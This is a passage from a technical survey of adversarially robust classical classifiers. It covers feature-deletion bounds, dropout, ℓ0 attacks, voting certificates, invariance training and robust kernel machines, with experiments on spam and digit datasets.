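Dekel and Shamir cap the largest absolute weight, which is the infinity norm of w, because they want the classifier to rely on many features. The same norm arises in their proof of a bound on the error rate under attack, which compares the trained classifier with random classifiers whose weights are close to its own. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, and each weight wⱼ moves by at most a small constant times vⱼ, then the score from any surviving set J moves by at most the same constant times V(J). The limit on the change therefore grows in proportion to the score the program requires. The separate limits on each weight's movement define a box around w, the cap on the largest absolute weight defines a box around zero, and the proof compares the volumes of the two boxes. The infinity norm is therefore convenient for the proof, but the proof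 doesn't show that another norm would protect less well.

Suppose every training point keeps a score of at least κV(J)/P on the correct side after any allowed deletion. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under attack is at most

2β/(n − 1), where β = ln(n/δ) + Σⱼ ln(4Pt/(κvⱼ))

The formula assumes that each term in the sum is positive. With 57 features of value 1, N = 10, t = κ = 1 and 4,000 training emails, the bound at 95% confidence is about 15%. With 50 training emails, it is far above 100% and therefore uninformative.

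The linear program also takes a lot of memory. Dekel and colleagues needed a server with 16 GB to solve it for MNIST, so they offer an alternative based on the Perceptron, which processes one training point at a time. For each point, the adversary deletes the most harmful set of features it is allowed to. If the loss is positive, the algorithm moves the weights of the remaining features towards the correct answer, then resets any weight above t to t and any weight below −t to −t. The final classifier averages the weights from all the steps. If the absolute feature values of each input add up to at most 1, the average loss during training exceeds that of the best fixed classifier by at most t√(2(d + 1)/n).

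Dekel and colleagues also cover features corrupted by noise. The adversary chooses which N features to corrupt, but their new values are random, between −1 and 1 with an average of zero. Because these values partly cancel out, 100 corrupted features with t = 1 lower the score by less than about 24.5 at least 95% of the time, whereas an attacker who chose the values could lower it by 100. A classifier with a large enough margin after deletions can therefore also cope with this kind of noise.

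### Experiments with chosen deletions

The difference from an ordinary SVM is clearest on an artificial dataset. Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 points with 20 features, flipped 20% of the labels, and added two features that were copies of the resulting label. With one copy deleted at test time, both classifiers made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error was 47.7%, close to chance, because it had put almost all its weight on the copies. The linear program's error was 22%, close to the best possible. However, Dekel and Shamir had given each copy a value of 10, compared with 1 for the other features, and set N to 20, so the program's settings already identified the two features that might be deleted.

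Dekel and Shamir also repeated Globerson and Roweis's random-deletion tests on spam and on the digits 4 and 7, with 50 training examples. The linear program had clearly lower error rates than both FDROP and the SVM.

In the journal version's larger tests, the simulated attacker knew the weights and deleted the features that did the most damage per unit of value until the budget ran out. When all features have equal value, this is the exact worst case. On spam and a small set of breast cancer data, the linear program and FDROP performed about equally well, and both beat the SVM. On two collections of handwritten digits, with 45 pairs of digits in each, the linear program and the Perceptron method both beat FDROP. The linear program seemed more accurate against deletions, while the Perceptron method did better when noise replaced the features.

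The digit tests depended on a favourable choice of values. When all the MNIST pixels had equal values, even a small limit on deletions let the attacker ruin every classifier, including the robust ones. Dekel and colleagues therefore set each pixel's value by how much information it gives about the label on its own, so deleting an informative pixel used up more of the attacker's limit. They argue that a designer could protect important pixels with more reliable sensors. Without such protection, an attacker would delete the informative pixels. The values also favoured the new methods, which trained with the same values that limited the attacker, while FDROP treats all features as equally easy to delete.

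### Average-case deletion

Preparing for the worst case may be too pessimistic if features fail at random. Suppose two of the four features disappear at random from the input of four ones. Both example classifiers then lose 3 points on average. The even classifier always keeps a score of 3, while the uneven one keeps 2 or 4 with equal probability, so its score is less predictable but no lower on average.

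In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014), van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues minimise the average loss under random deletion. Each feature disappears with probability q, and they divide the surviving ones by 1 − q to keep the average input unchanged. One could approximate this by training on many damaged copies of each point, but they compute the average over infinitely many copies directly. Write x̃ for the damaged input. For the squared loss,

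average of (y − w·x̃)² = (y − w·x)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

Random deletion therefore acts like a ridge penalty that is larger for features with large values. At q = 0.5, the penalty for the input of four ones is 12 for the uneven classifier and 9 for the even one.

Deep-learning researchers call random deletion during training dropout, and apply it to a network's internal units as well as its inputs. For logistic regression, van der Maaten and colleagues follow a 2013 analysis by Wager, Wang and Liang. If p is the predicted probability of the label +1, dropout adds approximately this penalty to the loss on each training point:

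½ p(1 − p) (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. By this approximation, the penalty barely limits the weight of a feature that appears only in inputs the classifier is sure about. Such a feature may be the main reason for the classifier's confidence, and an attacker would delete it first.

Van der Maaten and colleagues compared their method with FDROP on the full MNIST collection. They deleted a growing share of pixels at random and tuned each method on images with the same share missing. With half the pixels deleted, their method reduced the error of logistic regression by 60%. It also beat FDROP at every deletion rate, and they conclude that average-case training is better in this setting. However, the training conditions matched the test conditions, and they did not test deletions chosen by an adversary,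 which they consider much rarer in practice. Average-case training also helped when no features were deleted at test time, for instance cutting errors on Amazon product reviews by up to 22%.

### Attackers who choose the new values

Deletion only lets the attacker set a feature to zero. If the attacker can give a feature any value, changing one feature defeats every linear classifier that uses it, because wⱼxⱼ can become as negative as necessary. Evening out the weights does not help. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies what can replace a linear score when the attacker may change k features arbitrarily.

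Their classifier computes the products wⱼxⱼ, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. With k = 1, the uneven classifier's products for the input of four ones are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the truncated score is 2. If an attacker changes the first product to −1,000, the ordinary score falls to −997, but the truncated score stays at 2 because the classifier discards the −1,000 and one of the 1s. In general, the truncated score after an attack differs from the ordinary score before it by at most 8k times the largest absolute product, so large individual contributions are a weakness here too.

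Delgosha and colleagues then ask how many changes any classifier could withstand. In their simplest model, the two labels are equally likely, and each of d independent features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 1/√d or −1/√d, depending on the label. Without an attack, the best classifier is wrong 16% of the time. As d grows, truncation can keep the error at this level if the attacker changes somewhat fewer than √d features. If the attacker can change somewhat more than √d, no classifier does better than guessing. Each feature has almost the same distribution under both labels, so the attacker can make the two distributions identical by changing the feature with a probability of about 1/√d. Doing this for all d features takes about √d changes.

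The threshold applies to very large d and is of little use for data sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 features, as in the Android malware tests, √d is 100, but the paper's explicit upper bound on the error is already above 50% when the attacker changes one feature.

In this model, discarding the most informative feature can also make a classifier more robust. Suppose one feature has a mean of d^(−1/3) and all the others have means proportional to d^(−1/2). With a million features, the strong feature's mean is about ten times as large as the others. According to the analysis, a truncated classifier that keeps the strong feature can withstand up to roughly d^(1/3) = 100 changes, while one that ignores it can withstand roughly √d = 1,000. Dekel and Shamir use a milder version of the same idea when they cap the weights.

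In *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani proved that the √d threshold also holds for many other noise distributions if the features are independent and equally informative. When features differ, the 2021 analysis includes cases where the lowest achievable error rises gradually with the attacker's budget instead of jumping at a threshold.

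Both results assume that the designer knows the data distribution. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) removes this assumption. It proves that, with enough training points, adversarial training of a truncated linear classifier comes close to the best classifier of that type for any distribution. The number of points needed grows roughly in proportion to dk, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that training finds the weights with the fewest errors under a perfect attack, which is no longer a convex problem. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) uses truncation inside neural networks, where training is not convex anyway.

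### Certificates from voting

Voting protects against arbitrary changes to features while keeping each classifier's training convex. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) divides the features into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and lets the classifiers vote. An attacker who changes l features can affect at most l votes. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most 2, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is more than 2l. With nine classifiers, for example, a unanimous prediction stays the same when any four features are changed.

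The random subspace ensembles in the earlier spam tests also trained classifiers on parts of the vocabulary, but they averaged the scores, so one extreme value could outweigh the rest. A vote limits each classifier's influence, however extreme its score. Mesterharm and colleagues trained 25 classifiers to recognise italic letters and measured an error of about 6% on 5,248 unaltered test examples. They calculated from the vote margins that changing any five features of each example could raise the error to at most 10%. Voting works only if each group of features contains enough information to classify the input reasonably well. Doubling the number of changes the vote can tolerate means halving the number of features in each group.

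Random deletion can also provide certificates for sequences, such as text, where deleting one element shifts the later ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes RS-Del, a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues that combines a model's predictions on many randomly shortened copies of an input. If the winning label leads by a large enough margin, no attack limited to a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions can change the result. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method to deletion rates that depend on sequence length.

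Designers sometimes remove features on purpose, for instance to save the cost of a sensor. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a test for this decision, based on an upper bound computed for each feature. If the bound is below a threshold, a sparse model would not select that feature under any of a specified range of deployment conditions. The designer can then leave out the sensor without making the model worse under those conditions. The guarantee does not cover the failure of a sensor that the model uses.

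## Training with invariances

Deleting features is only one of the changes that should not change a label. A handwritten 4 is still a 4 after a rotation of a few degrees, and spam is still spam when "Viagra" becomes "V1agra". Researchers call such a change an invariance. A norm limit describes many invariances poorly. Shifting an image by one pixel, for example, can turn dozens of pixels from black to white without changing the digit. Training with invariances instead uses the designer's description of the harmless changes.

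### Virtual support vectors

The most direct approach is to train on transformed copies of the training points, but this enlarges the training set and slows training. *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines* (Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik, 1996) proposed transforming only the support vectors, because removing the other training points would not change the SVM. The designer trains one SVM, applies the transformations to its support vectors, and trains a second SVM on the resulting "virtual" support vectors.

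Burges and Schölkopf (1996), in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, tried this on the full MNIST collection, shifting each support vector by one pixel in four directions. The test error fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, but training took twice as long. The total number of support vectors in the ten digit classifiers rose from 19,523 to 44,444, which also slowed classification. They then approximated each classifier with a small set of artificial points, which made classification 22 times faster than with the original SVM, at an error of 1.1%. The best neural network of the time had an error of 0.7%.

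A point beyond the margin in the first SVM may cross it once transformed, but the method leaves that transformed copy out of the second SVM's training set. Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001) report in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines* that a later technique, which builds the invariances into a nonlinear kernel, recognised digits better than virtual support vectors did.

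### Ellipsoids and polynomial paths

Instead of adding a few altered copies, a designer can surround each training point with a region Sᵢ and require the classifier to be right throughout it:

yᵢ(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every x in Sᵢ

Here ξᵢ is the loss on point i, as in the linear programs above. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, each adding a constraint, so the designer needs a shape that reduces these constraints to a few. Linearity helps because a linear classifier that satisfies the constraint at two inputs also satisfies it everywhere on the line segment between them.

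Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, use ellipsoids. If a matrix Σᵢ gives the shape of the ellipsoid around xᵢ and a number γᵢ gives its size, the worst input in it lowers the score by γᵢ‖Σᵢ^½ w‖. One constraint then covers the whole region:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γᵢ‖Σᵢ^½ w‖

When the ellipsoid is a ball of radius ε, the last term is ε‖w‖₂, the penalty for a 2-norm attack with a per-point budget. But an ellipsoid can be narrow in some directions. Suppose it extends 0.2 along the first feature and 1 along each of the other three. The classifier with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) then loses at most 1.83 points, while the one with four weights of 1.5 loses up to 2.62. The first classifier loses less because its large weight is on the feature that hardly changes.

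Training with these constraints is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem with standard solvers. Shivaswamy and colleagues developed this program for data with missing values, where the designer has only an estimate of each point's mean and covariance. To satisfy a point's constraint with probability at least κ under every distribution with that mean and covariance, the designer sets γ = √(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 4.4 for a probability of 95%. Assuming a normal distribution reduces γ to about 1.6.

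An ellipsoid doesn't fit rotation well, because a rotating image follows a curved path through the space of pixel values. *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2003) approximates this path by a polynomial in the angle θ. With a quadratic approximation, the label times the score, minus 1, has the form a + bθ + cθ², where a, b and c are linear in w apart from a constant. The classifier meets the margin along the whole path if this quadratic is never negative. This holds exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and 4ac ≥ b², or equivalently when the matrix with rows (a, b/2) and (b/2, c) is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Training under such matrix conditions is a semidefinite program, which is also convex.

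The solution also gives the hardest angle for each image. If the quadratic is 1 + 2θ + θ² = (1 + θ)², the path touches the margin at θ = −1. The image at that angle then acts as a support vector even though it isn't in the training set. Graepel and Herbrich call such images "truly virtual" support vectors.

This method becomes harder to use as the problem grows. Restricting the path to a range of angles doubles the degree of the polynomial. With several transformations at once, the matrix condition is stricter than necessary, because some polynomials in several variables fail it even though they are never negative. With a kernel, computing one matrix entry exactly takes time that grows with the fourth power of the number of features. A 16 × 16 image has 256 features, and 256⁴ is about 4 billion.

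Graepel and Herbrich tested the method on pairs of digits, with only 20 training images per pair. They rotated the two digits by 10 degrees in opposite directions. The method clearly beat an ordinary SVM and was slightly better than virtual support vectors.

### One convex loss for any set of transformations

Ellipsoids and polynomial paths each need their own type of program. Teo, Globerson and colleagues (2007), in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, replaced these programs, which they considered too slow for large data sets, with a single loss that accepts any set of transformations. Their classifier gives each possible label y a score f(x, y) and predicts the label with the highest score. The loss on a training point x with label y is

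l(x, y, f) = max over s and y′ of Γ(y, y′) [f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s)

Here s is one of the allowed transformations and y′ is any label. The term in square brackets is the amount by which y′ outscores the true label after the transformation. Δ is the penalty for predicting y′, typically 0 for the true label and 1 for any other. Γ is a nonnegative weight, which Teo and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments.

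With two labels, one can set f(x, +1) to half the ordinary score f(x) and f(x, −1) to minus half of it. The loss then becomes

max over s of max(0, 1 − y f(s(x)))

This is again the worst-case hinge loss. It equals the robust hinge loss when the transformations are all changes within a norm limit, and FDROP's loss when they are all possible deletions of K features.

Suppose the spammer facing the toy filter from the first section can respell "cheap", add "meeting", or do both. In the worst case, the spammer does both, which lowers the score to −0.7 and raises the hinge loss from 0 on the original message to 1.7.

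The loss is convex for the same reason as in adversarial training with a norm limit. For a fixed transformation and label, the expression inside the maximum is linear in the classifier's weights, plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex. This argument depends only on how the score varies with the weights, so it also covers kernel machines and allows transformations that are discontinuous or follow no formula.

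The loss is also at least the worst cost the classifier can incur. Let s* be the transformation that leads to the most costly prediction, and y* the label the classifier then predicts. As the predicted label, y* scores at least as high as y on s*(x), so the term in square brackets is not negative. The loss is a maximum over all pairs of labels and transformations, so it is at least Δ(y, y*, s*), the worst cost. If every error has a cost of 1, a loss below 1 therefore guarantees that no allowed transformation changes the prediction on that point.

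Many invariances hold only within limits. Rotating a 6 far enough produces a 9, and a few edits can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". Mirroring preserves an 8 but not a 2. The designer can exclude transformations that change the correct label from the training set of transformations, for some labels or for all. Teo and colleagues also allow a smaller penalty for errors on extreme transformations, such as an image too overexposed for anyone to label.

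In the two-label case, a smaller cost replaces the 1 in the hinge loss, which reduces the required margin. If the cost of an error is only 0.4 when the spammer makes both changes, the loss in the example falls from 1.7 to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. The 0.7 remains because Γ does not depend on the transformation. An extreme transformation that the classifier gets badly wrong can therefore dominate training even when its cost is close to zero. Teo and colleagues did not test the shrinking cost, because their experiments used a fixed cost of 0 or 1.

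### Column generation

The maximum may run over far too many transformations to list. Column generation keeps a short list for each training point, empty at first, and adds to it only when necessary:

1. For one training point, find the transformation and label with the largest loss under the current classifier.
2. If this loss exceeds the largest loss already on the point's list by more than a tolerance ε, add the transformation and label to the list as a new constraint.
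3. After adding a constraint, solve the SVM again using only the listed ones.
4. Go on to the next point, and stop after a full pass that adds nothing.

When the algorithm stops, no allowed transformation of any training point has a loss more than ε above the value the solver used. Each listed transformation has its own sample coefficient in the dual problem, so each new constraint adds a column to the kernel matrix.

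Teo and colleagues show that the running time grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², and they state without a detailed proof that a rate of 1/ε is possible. Neither rate depends on the number of transformations, which can be infinite. Teo and colleagues also describe an online version that takes one training point at a time, finds its worst transformation, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

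Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), apply a related solver, a bundle method, to FDROP. In each round it finds the worst deletions for every training point and uses them to compute a linear lower bound on the total loss. It then chooses the weights that minimise the regulariser plus the highest of the bounds so far. A few hundred rounds were enough in practice. Each round takes memory and time proportional to nd, the number of training points times the number of features. A standard solver for FDROP's quadratic program needs memory proportional to (nd)² and time proportional to (nd)³.

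All these solvers depend on an exact search for the worst transformation. If the search misses it, the certificate fails, column generation can stop too early, and the computed loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss. For a short list of transformations, the search can try them all, even with a kernel. Combining transformations soon makes this impractical, since five types with ten settings each give 100,000 versions of every image. A linear score often allows a shortcut such as sorting, but a kernel score generally does not.

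### Tests on digits and spam

For the digit test, Teo and colleagues chose 20 transformations of MNIST images: 12 shifts of one or two pixels, two rotations by 10 degrees, two changes of size and four slants. They trained SVMs with an RBF kernel on 10 to 50 images of each digit. One SVM used only the original images, another also used every transformed copy, and a third used the invariance loss. With 50 images per digit, the second SVM trained on 10,500 images.

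The two methods that used the transformations had similar errors, both much lower than the ordinary SVM's. The invariance loss needed about half as many support vectors as training on every copy, but more than the ordinary SVM. The experiment did not include the virtual support vector method, which also avoids copying every image and would have been a stronger baseline.

The spam test used word counts. The simulated spammer could multiply the counts of at most K words by any factor between l and u, where l ≤ 1 ≤ u. The new loss, FSCALE, generalises FDROP, which is the case where l = 0 and u = 1.

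Finding the worst rescaling again starts from each word's contribution to the score, ywⱼxⱼ. The spammer does the most damage by multiplying negative contributions by u and positive ones by l. The algorithm sorts the contributions and compares the damage from scaling up the most negative one and scaling down the most positive one. It applies the more harmful change and repeats until it has changed K words. With d words, the sorting takes time proportional to d log d.

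Suppose a spam message contains each of the toy filter's three words once. The contributions are 1.5 for "cheap", 1.0 for "pills" and −1.2 for "meeting", and the offset is −0.5, so the score is 0.8. With l = 0.5 and u = 8, halving "cheap" lowers the score by 0.75, while using "meeting" eight times instead of once lowers it by 8.4. A spammer who can change only one word would therefore choose "meeting", and the score would fall to −7.6.

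The data came from a 2006 spam-filtering competition at the machine-learning conference ECML. Teo and colleagues chose the parameters on a separate collection, then trained on 4,000 emails with 206,908 features and tested on 7,500 others. The table gives the average error over three test subsets, and the area under the ROC curve, where 100% is perfect.

| Loss | Changes allowed in training | Test error | Area under the ROC curve |
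|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | None | 25.25% | 83.63% |
| FDROP | Delete 14 words | 18.27% | 87.79% |
| FSCALE | Multiply the counts of up to 10 words by 0.5 to 8 | 16.29% | 89.14% |

FSCALE made about 35% fewer errors than the hinge loss. The advantage of both robust losses over the hinge loss was statistically significant, but Teo and colleagues report no test comparing FSCALE with FDROP. FSCALE also had three more parameters to tune than the hinge loss.

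Neither experiment included an attacker who adapted to the classifier. The test digits were unaltered, and the spam came from people who had never seen these filters. The results therefore show that invariances improve accuracy when training data are scarce or spam varies, but they do not measure resistance to evasion. Teo and colleagues could have measured it with little extra work, since the search they used in training also finds the worst rescaling of a test message.

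FSCALE also leaves out the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek studied. A word count of zero stays zero when multiplied, so the simulated spammer can repeat a harmless word already in the message but cannot add a new one.

### Invariance through the kernel

A designer can also penalise a kernel machine's sensitivity to a transformation, without searching for the worst case. Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, describe an earlier method called kernel warping. It measures how fast the score changes as a training image starts to rotate or shift, and adds the square of this rate to the regulariser. The penalty is quadratic, so the result is an ordinary kernel machine with a modified, closed-form kernel, and training remains convex.

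Ma and colleagues' new method can penalise the largest violation instead of the sum of squares, which is closer to worst-case training. It also covers relations between labels, such as the rule that an image of a cat is also an image of an animal. However, the penalty no longer corresponds to an ordinary kernel, and optimising the classifier's coefficients directly is not a convex problem. Ma and colleagues therefore solve a convex problem to compute new features for each input, then train a linear classifier on them.

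Ma and colleagues compared the methods on two pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images for each pair. The transformations were rotation, scaling and two shifts. On 4 and 9, the ordinary SVM was 97.1% accurate, kernel warping 98.0% and the new method 97.8%. On 2 and 3, the figures were 98.4%, 99.1% and 98.9%. Kernel warping, the older method, was ahead of the new one by two images in each test. The comparison was meant only as a check that the new method works, since squared penalties already suit these transformations. Neither method provides a certificate, because a penalty discourages sensitivity without setting a limit on it.

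### Exact invariance

An exactly invariant classifier gives an input and all its transformed versions the same score, even if the input looks nothing like the training data. This requirement removes most of a linear classifier's flexibility. If its score stays the same under every reordering of its features, it must give them all the same weight, as the one with four weights of 1.5 does. If a linear digit classifier's score stays the same under every shift, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite one, the score can depend only on the total amount of ink.

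Kernel machines have more room. If the transformations form a group, meaning that one can combine and reverse them without leaving the set, averaging a suitable kernel over the group gives an invariant kernel:

k_inv(x₁, x₂) = (1/|G|) Σ k(g(x₁), x₂), summed over every g in the group G

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group. The gain in accuracy can be large: Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that for a finite group it is equivalent to multiplying the number of training points by |G|. But the average has |G| terms for each pair of inputs, or about 3.6 million if the group contains all reorderings of ten features. Averaging over a random sample of the group takes less computation but makes the kernel only approximately invariant.

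*Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids going through the whole group. If two transformations each leave a function unchanged, applying one after the other also leaves it unchanged. The algorithm therefore only needs to consider a set of generators, which are transformations that can be combined to produce all the others. A group G needs at most log₂|G| generators, and two are enough for all the reorderings of a list: swapping the first two items and moving every item along by one place.

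The algorithm writes the function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, which on a circle are sines and cosines. A transformation that preserves distances mixes only waves of the same frequency, so invariance becomes a set of linear equations in the waves' coefficients. For example, if a function on a circle is unchanged by quarter turns, the equations set every coefficient to zero except those of waves that repeat 0, 4, 8 and so on times around the circle.

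The algorithm estimates the coefficients from the training data, drops the high frequencies, and moves the remaining coefficients to the nearest values that satisfy the equations. Finding these values means solving a small convex quadratic program for each frequency, which has a closed-form solution. The running time is polynomial in the number of training points and in log|G|, and the error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary kernel ridge regression. The theorem does not include the gain that Tahmasebi and Jegelka found for the averaged kernel.

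The result applies to regression with squared error, so it does not cover SVMs. It also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a smooth space such as a sphere, and that computing the waves takes little computation. Soleymani and colleagues tested the algorithm on an artificial function of ten variables that stays the same when any variable changes sign. These sign changes form a group of 1,024 transformations. The algorithm's error was of the same order as that of kernel ridge regression, whose predictions were not invariant.

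If a classifier's score is exactly invariant to a group of transformations, an attacker limited to those transformations cannot change it. But most of a spammer's changes do not form a group, because every transformation in a group must be reversible, and deleting a word is not. A group can also include transformations that change the correct label. For example, one that contains a rotation by 10 degrees also contains a rotation by 180 degrees, so a digit classifier invariant to it cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

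### Excessive invariance

Confusing 6 with 9 in this way is an example of excessive invariance, in which a classifier gives the same output after a change that alters the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes an image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A classifier trained to withstand changes of that size still labels the changed image a 3.

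The problem arises because simple distances between inputs do not match differences in meaning. A small change in the right place can turn one digit into another, while a larger change elsewhere leaves the digit as it was. If the training budget is below the smallest change that alters the label, the classifier may still make mistakes on larger, harmless changes, and if it is above, training forces the classifier to ignore some changes that alter the label. A distance that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would solve this, but constructing one is as hard as the original task, because one could then classify any input perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

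Tramèr and colleagues also give an artificial example in which a linear classifier fails this way. One feature is always 0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true label. Another is 1 or −1 and only happens to agree with the label in almost all of the collected data. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. When both features agree with the label and have positive weights w₁ and w₂, the worst-case value of y f(x) is

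0.5w₁ + w₂ − 0.99(w₁ + w₂) = −0.49w₁ + 0.01w₂

Any weight on the first feature increases the worst-case loss, so robust training favors the second feature. A classifier that uses only the second feature has high robust accuracy on the collected data but ignores the only feature that matters.

A list of invariances can be too broad and allow changes that alter an example's correct label. For example, deleting 14 words, as FDROP does in the spam test, may remove everything that made a short message spam. Teo and colleagues chose the parameters K, l and u by their effect on accuracy, and did not check whether people would still call the altered messages spam.

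To measure excessive invariance, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST images so that people would read a different digit, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated method moved each image towards a similar image of another digit, and one of the researchers edited 50 others by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

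The researchers then tested a neural network certified to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of this size. On the automated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is valid, but it treats the original label as correct even when people see a different digit.

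Undefended networks did better on this test. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the automatically generated images that people labeled differently from the originals, while a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none. These figures come from deep networks and a small number of images, but the mismatch between distance and meaning does not depend on the type of classifier.

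Adding true invariances to training helped somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on images that an adversary first rotated and shifted slightly and then changed pixel by pixel. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained against pixel changes alone, but they still did worse than an undefended network when the limit on pixel changes was large.

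## Robust training of kernel machines

A change δ moves a linear score by w·δ wherever the input lies. With a kernel, the same change can raise the score of one input and lower that of another. Take an SVM with one input feature and an RBF kernel with γ = 1, trained on a point at 0 with the label +1 and a point at 2 with the label −1. Its score is

f(x) = 1.02 [exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²)]

The score is 1 at the first training point, −1 at the second, and 0 at the boundary, x = 1. An attacker who starts at x = −0.5 has to move right by 1.5 to reach the boundary. But the score peaks near x = 0, so at x = −0.5 it falls towards the left. An attacker who follows the slope down keeps moving left, and the score approaches zero without changing sign.

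Training against such an attacker is still convex in the function f, for the same reason as with the invariance loss. But finding the worst δ is hard, because a search can get stuck, as the attacker at −0.5 does. The best f may also be harder to write down. An ordinary kernel machine needs one coefficient per training point and class, but as Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, a function of this form is not guaranteed to be optimal under attack. Researchers have avoided the search by moving the attack inside the kernel or by treating the score as linear near each training point.

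### Attacks in the kernel's feature space

Every kernel corresponds to a map φ that turns an input into a new list of features, possibly infinitely long, with k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). A kernel machine is a linear classifier in these new features. The length of its weight vector, ‖f‖, satisfies ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro and colleagues let the attacker add any vector d of length at most δ to φ(x). This moves the score by at most δ‖f‖, so the worst-case squared error is

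(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

This is the formula for linear regression under a 2-norm attack, with ‖f‖ in place of ‖w‖. The paper covers only regression, but the same step gives a worst-case hinge loss of max(0, 1 − y f(x) + δ‖f‖) for an SVM.

The attacker in feature space is at least as strong as one who changes the input, provided the input change Δx moves φ(x) by a distance of at most δ. For any such Δx, φ(x + Δx) − φ(x) is one of the vectors d that the formula allows, so the formula gives an upper bound on the resulting loss.

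To use this bound, a designer needs to know which input changes move φ(x) by at most δ. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x + Δx) is 2 − 2k(x, x + Δx). Requiring this to be at most δ² gives

Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²):  ‖Δx‖₂ ≤ √( (1/γ) ln(2/(2 − δ²)) )

Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁):  ‖Δx‖₁ ≤ (1/γ) ln(2/(2 − δ²))

The table gives the resulting limits for γ = 1.

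| Feature-space budget δ | Gaussian kernel: 2-norm of the input change | Laplacian kernel: 1-norm of the input change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

For small budgets, the Gaussian limit shrinks in proportion to δ and the Laplacian limit in proportion to δ². A small feature-space budget therefore guarantees very little with a Laplacian kernel. The corresponding table in the paper has δ where these formulas have δ², because the proof treats the squared distance as the distance. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the published formula gives a Gaussian limit of 0.226, more than three times what the bound supports, and a Laplacian limit of 0.051, ten times what it supports.

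The bound can be loose even with the correct formula. In the two-point example, ‖f‖ is 1.43 and the score at x = 0 is 1, so a feature-space change must have length at least 1/1.43 = 0.70 to alter the prediction. This guarantees that the prediction stays the same for input changes smaller than 0.53, but the decision boundary is 1 away. Under an RBF kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, so the inputs map to a curved surface in feature space. Adding the vector d to φ(x) can give a point off that surface that corresponds to no input.

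### Training by repeated ridge regression

Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the worst-case squared error using an algebraic identity. For positive numbers a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1, reached at η = a/(a + b). With a = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| and b = δ‖f‖, the identity splits the loss on each training point into a weighted squared error and a weighted penalty δ²‖f‖². For example, if the error is 1 and δ‖f‖ is 0.5, then η is 2/3, the weights are 1.5 and 3, and the loss is 1.5 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.25 = (1 + 0.5)².

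The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Fit f by kernel ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared errors plus a penalty on ‖f‖².
2. Recompute every η, and with it the weights and the strength of the penalty, from the new f.

A small constant keeps the weights finite when a training error approaches zero. Each fit takes time proportional to n³ for n training points, but a few rounds are usually enough.

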